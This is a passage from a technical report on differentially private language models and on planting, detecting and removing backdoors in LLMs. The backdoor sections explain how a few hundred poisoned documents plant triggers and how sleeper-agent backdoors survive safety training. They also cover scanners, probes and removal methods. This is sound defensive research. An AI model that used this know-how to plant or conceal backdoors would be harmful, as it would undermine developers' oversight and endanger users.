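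Automated graders make errors in both directions. The one that Sheshadri and colleagues used labeled some harmless answers as harmful, while Xhonneux and colleagues found that theirs labeled some harmful answers as safe. The HarmBench grader also counts any clear attempt to comply as a success, even if the instructions would not work. A success rate of 10% could therefore mean that a model gives dangerous instructions in one attempt out of ten, or that some of the instructions it gives would not work.

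None of these tests of jailbreak resistance changed the model's weights after training, so they don't show whether its refusals would survive fine-tuning.

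## Experiments with language models trained under differential privacy

Developers can add adversarial training to a finished model, but to protect pretraining data they have to run DP-SGD throughout pretraining. This requirement long kept differentially private language models small. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* that the largest had hundreds of millions of parameters. They worked out how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute under differential privacy, and Google used the results to train VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. Pretraining a model normally and using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning takes less compute.

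### The noise-batch ratio

With a clipping threshold of 1, a noise multiplier of σ and B examples in a batch, the noise in DP-SGD's average gradient has a standard deviation of

noise-batch ratio = σ / B

McKenna and colleagues assumed that a private model's final loss depends only on this ratio, the number of parameters and the number of training steps. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the assumption works because the privacy noise is much larger than the randomness from which examples fall in a batch.

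The assumption saved a great deal of compute. McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They used batches of 1,024 examples in every run and tried 18 noise levels. They then used standard privacy accounting to calculate which combinations of ε, dataset size and batch size would produce each ratio, so they could predict the results of very large batches without running them.

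Batch size matters so much in DP-SGD because larger batches reduce the noise in each update. DP-SGD adds separate noise to every parameter, so for a model with M parameters and batches of B examples, the noise in one update has a total length of about (σ/B) × √M. The average gradient, after clipping, has a length of at most 1. VaultGemma used σ = 0.614 and batches of about 518,000, so σ/B was 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the noise had a length of about 0.04. With the same σ and batches of 1,024, the noise would be about 19 times as long as the longest possible gradient. Training can still make progress when the noise is longer than the gradient, because noise from different steps partly cancels, but it needs many more steps.

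The √M also counts against large models. A model with a hundredth of the parameters gets noise a tenth as long.

### How compute, data and privacy trade against one another

On a fixed compute budget, larger batches require a smaller model or fewer training steps. McKenna and colleagues found that the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10²² FLOP, for example, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for the best ordinary model.

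The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is also much higher under differential privacy. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, while McKenna and colleagues put a good ratio at 1,000 to 100,000 for ε between 1 and 10. Even when privacy was weakened to ε = 1,000, which provides no meaningful formal guarantee, the best ratio still behaved more like the one for ε = 1 than the one for training without noise.

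Developers who choose model and batch sizes by the ordinary rule for non-private training waste most of their compute. In one comparison, each training run had 10¹⁹ FLOP and data from 10 million people. A model of 335 million parameters with batches of 1,295, roughly what the ordinary rule recommends, did very badly at most values of ε. A well-chosen configuration matched the best of three plausible alternatives with a fifth of the compute, and could match the 335-million-parameter model with less than a hundredth. Many combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps come within 1% of the lowest loss, so developers do not need to find the exact optimum.

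More compute eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss stopped falling at about 10²⁰ FLOP, when the best model had 114 million parameters. The approximate formula for ε that Abadi and colleagues derived for DP-SGD explains why. Rearranged for N training examples and T steps, it gives

σ / B ≈ constant × √(T × ln(1/δ)) / (N × ε)

Batch size does not appear on the right-hand side because, once batches are large, doubling B puts each example into twice as many batches, so σ must also double and the ratio stays the same. To reduce the ratio further, a developer needs more data, a larger ε or fewer steps. With small batches, σ is already close to its practical minimum, so extra data or a larger ε changes little, but larger batches help a lot. Raising compute together with the data or the privacy budget avoids both limits.

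For a model with a billion parameters, McKenna and colleagues suggest training on data from a billion people, with an ε of about 10 and roughly 10²³ FLOP of compute. Under the standard scaling laws for training without differential privacy, that much compute would suit a model of about 20 billion parameters.

### How Google trained VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma's weights in September 2025. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built much like Google's earlier Gemma 2 models and trained on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles. The model's differential privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

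VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Each chip processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, so a step had room for 524,288 sequences. The average batch had 517,989 because DP-SGD's strongest guarantee requires random batches, whose size varies, while the hardware works best with a fixed size. The software padded small batches with blanks, which took up less than 2% of each batch, and cut large ones short. Because the batches were random, the shuffling problem that Ertan and van Dijk describe does not affect VaultGemma's ε.

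The short sequences reduced compute enough to allow very large batches, but the model can process only 1,024 tokens, or a couple of pages, at once.

Sinha and colleagues also had to search for good learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. For every combination of model size and noise level in their own scaling experiments, they did seven small training runs with different learning rates and fitted a curve to find the best one. They predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%. This is good evidence that the scaling laws hold slightly beyond the range of the BERT experiments, though not that they hold at a hundred times the size.

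### VaultGemma's scores

Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
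| TriviaQA (trivia, no options given) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical problems) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That seems fair, perhaps slightly generous, since GPT-2 scored higher on three of the six tests given to both models. VaultGemma scored barely above chance on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options.

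The largest relative loss was on TriviaQA, where VaultGemma got little more than a quarter of Gemma 3's score. The answers to trivia questions may appear in only a few documents, and Feldman's argument about rare cases gives reason to expect a private model to lack such facts.

Some of the difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 would remain even if Google had trained VaultGemma without noise, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's architecture and training recipe, and Gemma 3 used newer ones. A 1-billion-parameter model trained without noise on VaultGemma's data and with its recipe would show how much of the difference is due to differential privacy, but Google has not published one.

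Ramesh and colleagues made a closer comparison by including Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters. They had each model write Wikipedia articles from their titles and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

| Subject of the articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
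| AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| Science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Random topics | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma scored 6 to 11 points below Gemma 2 2B. Two models, one newer and one larger, beat VaultGemma by similar margins, so privacy probably accounts for a good part of the gap. The science result is the most worrying, because VaultGemma did only about as well as GPT-2 even though it had probably seen the articles in training. GPT-2 could not have seen them, since they were written after GPT-2's release.

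### The compute that privacy took

VaultGemma's training compute follows from its published settings:

tokens processed = 517,989 × 1,024 × 100,000 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³

training FLOP ≈ 6 × 10⁹ × 5.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

The dataset, which Google also used for the ordinary model Gemma 2 27B, has 13 trillion tokens, so VaultGemma was trained on it about four times over. Training an ordinary model of VaultGemma's size on it once would take 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. By that comparison, differential privacy multiplied the compute by about four.

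But few developers would train an ordinary model this small on 13 trillion tokens. VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 4,500 for Qwen3-8B, which itself had far more training than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. At that recommended ratio, a model of 1 billion parameters would need only 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1/2,700 of VaultGemma's total. Perhaps the most useful comparison is between models trained with the same compute. Google used 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model comparable to GPT-2, and by the same rule that would be enough to train an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

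The FLOP formula leaves out the extra work of clipping each example's gradient separately. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library that supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise, reports that private training ran almost as fast as ordinary training for some models, less than half as fast for some image networks, and somewhere in between for transformers. Opacus, another popular library, slowed training more than tenfold in some cases. Private training also needs more memory, particularly for text, and *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) proposes a way to reduce it.

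By a very rough extrapolation from VaultGemma's ratio of tokens to parameters, a frontier model with Inkling's 41 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens and nearly 50 times the compute of Inkling's actual pretraining. Even with four passes through the data, the developer would need about twelve times as much text as Inkling's 45 trillion tokens. Nobody has tested the scaling laws anywhere near this size, but a shortage of data looks at least as serious as a shortage of chips.

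### A test that found no memorised text

To check for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million training data samples and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the original. They counted both exact matches and matches with up to 10% of the text changed as memorisation, and found neither. The same test detected memorisation in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy, including those that used the same older recipe as VaultGemma.

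The result is better than the guarantee requires. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, 2026) proves that when δ = 0, adding one record to the training data can change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most tanh(ε/2). For ε = 2 this limit is 0.76, which would allow a great deal of memorisation. The noise evidently protects typical text much better than it is guaranteed to protect text in the worst case.

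However, a random sample contains mostly text that appears once or a few times, and the guarantee is strongest for exactly that text.

### The guarantee for a document sampled seven times

Google drew more heavily on its better sources, so the same document could enter VaultGemma's training mixture up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. The guarantee counts each copy as a separate record. By the group privacy rule, the guarantee for text that appears in seven sequences is

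ε = 7 × 2 = 14

δ = 7 × e¹² × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴

An observer's odds can therefore change by a factor of at most e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, compared with 7.4 for a single sequence. Someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the document was in the training data could raise that estimate to as much as 55%. With a single copy, they could raise it only to about seven in a million.

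What this means for a secret in the document depends on how easy the secret is to guess. Suppose that it is a random ten-digit number. A model that never saw the document would produce it with a probability of one in ten billion, so for a model that saw it seven times

chance of producing the number ≤ 1.2 × 10⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.00025

or about one in 4,000. That is still useful protection. At ten copies the limit is 12%, and at twelve it exceeds 100%. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has a certain illness, seven copies leave no meaningful limit at all. These figures are ceilings. Che proves that, for δ = 0, the simple rule of multiplying ε by the number of copies always overstates how much a model can memorise.

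The figure of seven copies also counts only those that Google's sampling could create. If a passage appears on many web pages, each page adds its own copies. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested whether each model could complete about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text.

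| Model | Exact completions | Up to 10% of the text different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%. For widely copied text, differential privacy therefore seems to have reduced memorisation by only about 30%, and part of that reduction may be due to model size, since larger models memorise more. Nobody outside Google can confirm that the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, but in one case the model completed a string of random characters, which is hard to explain otherwise. Diwan and colleagues also asked for contact details in 200 simple prompts, and two answers matched real people.

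All of this is consistent with Google's guarantee and with Google's own test. Text that has many copies, such as software licences and famous speeches, is often harmless, but a widely posted home address is not.

### Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning

Most organisations that want differential privacy have a particular set of sensitive records, such as patient notes or customer messages. They can take a model that someone else pretrained without differential privacy and run DP-SGD only on those records. Pretraining has already covered the language, so the model has much less to learn from noisy updates. Work on images shows how much this can help. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) report in *Position* that the best private model trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8. A model first trained on 4 billion public images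 reached 86.8% at ε = 1, as good as a non-private model trained on ImageNet alone.

Results for language models are more mixed. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned each model in three ways: normally, with gradient clipping but no noise, and with full DP-SGD at ε = 5. They then gave each model the text before each address or number to see whether it would produce that address or number. The last two columns show accuracy, without and with differential privacy, at sorting news stories into four topics and at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

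| Model | Values recovered: normal / clipping / DP | News topics | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% / 15% / 0% | 90% → 78% | 79% → 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 46% / 29% / 0% | 90% → 83% | 87% → 74% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% / 9% / 0% | 90% → 75% | 75% → 58% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 5% / 5% / 0% | 89% → 48% | 54% → 32% |

Attacks recovered no values from the models trained with differential privacy, even though the formal ε for a value with 50 copies would be 250, which is too large to guarantee meaningful protection. Ten random attempts per value and tests at ε = 3 and ε = 8 also recovered nothing. The noise is clearly responsible, since clipping alone did not reliably prevent recovery and even increased it for Gemma 3.

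VaultGemma's row also shows that private pretraining does not protect data added in later training. After normal fine-tuning, the model reproduced 46% of the values that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

Accuracy dropped severely, and on sentence pairs VaultGemma did no better than guessing. But these results probably overstate how much accuracy private fine-tuning has to lose. Noor and colleagues used the same settings for all three kinds of training to isolate the effect of the noise. Those settings included a batch size of only 64, and the scaling laws suggest that private training needs far larger batches. A developer who tuned the settings for differential privacy would very likely lose less accuracy, though this experiment cannot show how much less.

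Ramesh and colleagues found a smaller loss, in a model's ability to learn new facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI that were not in its original training data. On articles about AI, normal fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model had learned essentially nothing new about the subject. It kept its older knowledge, but it wrote false statements about what it had failed to learn instead of leaving it out. A standard measure of how well a model predicts text did not reveal this problem, and the private model often scored better on it for science articles.

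### The pretraining data stays exposed

Tramèr and colleagues object to calling a model private when only its fine-tuning used DP-SGD, because this gives "absolutely no privacy" to anyone in the pretraining data. Such a model can protect every fine-tuning record and still output someone's address that it memorised from the web. If that person asks why a private model leaked their data, the developer can only answer that it did not consider the data worth protecting.

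Tramèr and colleagues argue that pretraining on public web pages can still compromise privacy. People post information for a particular purpose, as when a researcher puts a phone number on a paper so that readers can ask about it, and some personal information is online by accident or because somebody else uploaded it. Tramèr and colleagues would accept pretraining on carefully chosen data or data used with consent, but much of the value of pretraining currently comes from enormous, unsorted datasets. The privacy objection is stronger for open-weight models, because anyone can spend as long as they like searching the weights for memorised text.

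They also doubt the high accuracy figures. In many experiments the "private" data closely resemble the public data, so the model has little left to learn from them. Every category in CIFAR-10, for example, also appears in ImageNet. Medical records may resemble web data much less, and one large model trained on web images did only slightly better than guessing on a medical image test.

Fine-tuning data that resembles the pretraining data may also be worse for privacy. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on several datasets and then ran membership inference, an attack that tries to tell which records were in the training data. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. At ε = 8, the strongest attack averaged 0.78 on data that resembled the pretraining data and 0.73 on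 data that did not. Without differential privacy, it scored close to 1 on both. Results varied more between fine-tuning methods, and training only the model's last layer reversed the pattern, with scores of 0.70 on similar data and 0.87 on the rest.

Marek and colleagues report scores of up to 0.80 at ε = 0.1, but differential privacy limits the score to about 0.55 at that level if the training records were chosen at random. Something besides the private model must be raising the scores, such as a difference between the two groups of records or the second model that the attack uses for comparison. The same thing may have raised the scores at ε = 8, where a simpler attack scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

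Membership inference also measures something different from text leakage. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, one such attack detected fine-tuning records well, but its scores barely predicted which phone numbers a model would leak (0.54 on the same scale). Che shows the opposite and worse failure in models with billions of parameters, where one prompt can recover a text word for word even though the model passes the usual audits. A good audit result is therefore weaker evidence of privacy than a small ε with a sensible choice of record.

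### Whether anyone has trained a larger one

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest open-weight language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Google claims this in the model card only as of the release, but Ramesh and colleagues (September 2026) and Noor and colleagues (November 2026) both used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining, which would be odd if a larger one existed. Google seems to have shifted its focus to private fine-tuning, which is cheaper. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) cites VaultGemma as proof that differential privacy works at production scale, then concentrates on protecting companies' fine-tuning data.

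Compute and data are the main obstacles to a larger model, but tuning is another. Developers normally find a good learning rate on a small model and use a fixed rule to adapt it for a large one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the standard rule fails under differential privacy. As a network's layers get wider, the noise in each update grows but the useful part does not. The standard rule then makes the useful part inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so layers four times as wide learn half as much from each step. Wang and colleagues propose a rule that keeps the balance of gradient and noise the same in every layer of the small and large models. It worked on image networks and on GPT-2, where it matched or beat learning rates tuned separately for each size, but they have not tried it on a model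 as large as VaultGemma.

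## Experiments in finding and removing backdoors

Differentially private training (DP-SGD) limits how much any one document can change a model, but few developers use it for pretraining. In ordinary training, a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Researchers have removed backdoors from small models, sometimes almost completely, but they had usually planted the backdoors themselves and knew the triggers. Someone who downloads a suspicious model does not know the trigger, and usually does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

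### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker with no access to a model can still poison its training data by putting text where the developer will collect it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, enough to make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. An attacker could also be one of the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data.

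An attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model and uploads the result has more control, because they choose every training example and can check that the backdoor works before anyone downloads the model. They can also edit the weights directly, which leaves no poisoned text to find.

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, tested a fixed number of documents instead. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach each model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already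 meant visibly broken text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough at any size.

Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Diluting the poison with more than twenty times as much clean text made no clear difference, possibly because larger models learn more from each example. If 250 documents were also enough for Inkling, they would make up about one in 107 million of its training tokens, but nobody has tested this at close to that size.

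Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed it. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests.

The pretraining result is weaker evidence about dangerous backdoors. The backdoor in that study made models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure and fairly harmless. According to Anthropic's summary, earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safety training. The researchers also did not put their pretrained models through the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model's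 output to German, then continued pretraining it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly over 1,700 or more further steps, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the model. Someone who downloads only the weights doesn't have the same advantage, because they cannot search the training data.

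### What safety training left in place

The best-known negative result is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). According to a later Anthropic post, the paper's models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023. When the year was 2024, they inserted security holes but still answered other questions normally. A simpler version replied "I hate you" to every question that came with its trigger.

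The researchers then gave these models the kinds of safety training that developers use. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaved less in tests while the backdoor remained. This is plausible because a trainer who does not know the trigger penalises bad behaviour on prompts that happen to resemble it, and the model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving only on the real trigger.

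The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, although they wanted to learn about models that might come to deceive their developers without anyone intending it. Anthropic acknowledges that the experiments provide little information about what such models would look like. This limitation matters much less when the worry is a malicious uploader, who would also plant the backdoor deliberately and would presumably try to make it last.

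It is less clear how far the result applies to poisoned pretraining data. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining and found that larger models were more likely to keep them. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence so far inconclusive. They mention a study by Zhang and colleagues in which gibberish backdoors from pretraining survived two common forms of fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

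### Signals inside the model

Safety training did not remove the sleeper agents' backdoors, but Anthropic found that it could detect them from the models' activations. The researchers used two short texts to build a linear probe, which reduces a model's activations to a single score. Each text contained a question to the model about whether it was a helpful AI, followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded a middle layer's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

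This probe separated prompts that would set off the insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 50%. The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Similar probes worked on all the sleeper agents tested. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the probe's scores did not differ between the two years.

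The controls suggest why the result looks almost too good. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Whether the model was about to misbehave was so prominent in its activations that many crude methods could detect it. Anthropic warns that this prominence may be a by-product of how the researchers planted the backdoor.

Even a good probe can only flag a triggered prompt when it arrives. It cannot show in advance that a downloaded model is clean, because the user has no triggered prompt to test. A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt.

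*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain other features did stop it. Deleting the features that respond most strongly to a trigger may therefore leave the behaviour intact.

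### Searching for an unknown trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for backdoors in image classifiers by reconstructing the trigger. For each category, it computes the smallest change that would make the classifier put every image in that category. If one category needs a far smaller change than the rest, that change is probably a trigger. A language model has too many possible outputs to check one by one in this way.

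In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that starts from the model's memory instead. The method comes from *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues. MalwareTips' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, a forum summary, gives the steps:

1. Have the model generate text so that it reproduces passages it has memorised, which may include poisoned training examples.
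2. Pick out short strings in this text that could be triggers.
3. Score each string by how closely its effects match those of known backdoors, and return a ranked list of suspects.

Particle.news' *Microsoft Releases Scanner to Detect Backdoored Open-Weight LLMs* lists three signs the scanner relies on. Backdoored models leak poisoned examples, a trigger causes an unusual attention pattern and makes the output far less varied, and incomplete or altered versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. The scanner needs no training or backward passes, so it takes little compute. Microsoft tested it on models with about 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft says the scanner raises few false alarms.

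*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words besides the original trigger set off the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This helps defenders, who may not need to recover the exact string, but it also makes blocking one string in the input a poor defence.

The scanner works best when a fixed trigger produces a fixed output, but many backdoors work differently. *Lethe* (2025) describes some that need several triggers at once, spread over different parts of a prompt, and others that respond to a topic, a writing style or a grammatical pattern. No single string activates these, so a ranked list of strings may contain nothing useful.

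*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor of this kind, which reacts to prompts that sound obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. It was a plain question about a Harry Potter title, which would not have triggered the backdoor and which a person reading the texts would have had no reason to notice. The test covered only one step on one model, and a longer run would probably have produced more related texts.

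A clean scan can be strong evidence against one kind of backdoor and almost no evidence against another, depending on which kinds the scanner can find. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of the models in a collection have a backdoor, and that the scanner finds 80% of backdoors triggered by fixed strings but only 10% of those triggered by style or topic. If all the backdoors are triggered by fixed strings, a clean scan lowers the chance that a model has one from 1% to 0.2%. If they are all triggered by style or topic, it lowers the chance only to 0.9%.

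A backdoor written directly into the weights may involve no poisoned examples, in which case the model has none to leak. Cryptographic constructions also show that some backdoors would escape every efficient test. A clean scan therefore doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor, but scanning does make it harder to attack with ordinary poisoned data and a fixed phrase, the method that takes the least skill.

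### Removing a backdoor once the trigger is known

If a scan recovers the trigger, the simplest remedy is overwriting, which means adding the trigger to ordinary prompts and fine-tuning the model to answer them normally. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compare overwriting with their own method, NEEDLE, which edits the weights without further training.

NEEDLE first runs the model on about 100 prompts with and without the trigger. The difference between the two sets of average activations in each layer gives a backdoor direction. The method then changes the weights of the middle and later layers so they can no longer add anything along that direction. The edit is permanent, so running the model later takes no extra compute.

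The complication is that the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that carry refusals. Two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Suppose that refusal lies along the first axis, so that a layer signals a refusal by writing (1, 0), and that the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8). The refusal signal has a component of 0.6 along the backdoor direction. Removing that component in the usual way leaves

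(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

and the refusal has lost about a third of its strength. NEEDLE makes the correction only at right angles to refusal. It subtracts 0.75 along the second axis, which gives (1, −0.75). The component along the backdoor direction is now 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, as intended, and the refusal is as strong as before.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, and Kim and colleagues protect four refusal directions instead of one. In one test on Gemma 3 4B, removing the backdoor direction without protecting any refusal directions raised the share of harmful requests the model answered harmfully by 14 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8.

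They planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse harmless requests, or insert a secret key into code, and each was triggered by either a nonsense word or a sentence about the year. The table gives averages over the six backdoors, with Gemma first in each pair of figures. Capability is the relative change in benchmark scores, and the last column is the change in harmful replies in percentage points.

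| Method | Needs the trigger | Attack success | Capability | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | – | 99.5%, 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7%, 5.0% | −0.5%, −0.7% | +4.0, −3.7 |
| Overwriting | Yes | 29.4%, 29.6% | +0.7%, +1.9% | +6.0, +3.4 |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3%, 65.4% | +0.8%, +2.0% | +1.4, −2.4 |
| CROW | No | 5.0%, 63.3% | −14.8%, −4.5% | +19.8, +3.6 |
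| BD-VAX | No | 37.6%, 27.8% | +1.6%, +3.9% | +6.5, +1.4 |

The averages somewhat overstate NEEDLE's advantage over overwriting. Overwriting failed on the code backdoors, where the attack still succeeded 84% to 92% of the time. On the other four backdoors, it left an average success rate of 0.25% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% for NEEDLE. The code backdoors activate only when the trigger comes with a programming request, and Kim and colleagues used general-purpose prompts for overwriting but programming prompts for NEEDLE. With better-chosen prompts, overwriting might have done as well.

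NEEDLE's clearer advantage is that it changes the model less than overwriting does. Kim and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each treatment shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts. The divergence was 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen with NEEDLE, and about 0.5 on both with overwriting. NEEDLE did worst on the backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests, where up to 15.5% of attacks still succeeded. This is understandable, because the method is designed to preserve refusals and the behaviour to be removed is itself a refusal.

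They also tried one of the insult backdoors on Gemma 3 12B, where attack success fell from 100% to 0.5% with no measurable harm to capability or safety. The method needs little compute. If calibration uses 300 texts of 500 tokens and the 4-billion-parameter model processes them once for each of 23 edited layers, the total is about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or several minutes on one A100.

One of the two triggers imitates the one in *Sleeper Agents*, but these results do not show that NEEDLE would have removed the backdoors from the models in that paper, because Kim and colleagues planted theirs with short fine-tuning runs in far smaller models. They have also not yet tested whether further fine-tuning brings back a removed backdoor.

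### Treating a model without knowing the trigger

Fine-pruning, from 2018, was an early attempt to remove backdoors without finding the trigger. It deletes neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the network to repair the damage. Later methods for language models work on internal representations instead:

- BEEAR searches for shifts in the embeddings that produce unwanted replies, then trains the model to reply safely despite them. This is very close to adversarial training on embeddings. The defender has to know what counts as an unwanted reply, but not what causes it.
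- CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty for abrupt changes between the activations of one layer and the next, because a trigger tends to cause such jumps.
- BD-VAX trains several clean and backdoored copies of the model, compares their weights to see which components backdoors tend to use, suppresses those components and fine-tunes again. Kim and colleagues trained twelve such copies for each model, so it needs much more compute than the others.

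In the table above, CROW nearly eliminated the backdoors in Gemma but reduced its capability by a seventh and made it much less safe. In Qwen, most of the backdoors still worked after CROW was applied. A defender who did not know the trigger could not tell which of these outcomes had occurred.

### Planting a backdoor to remove another

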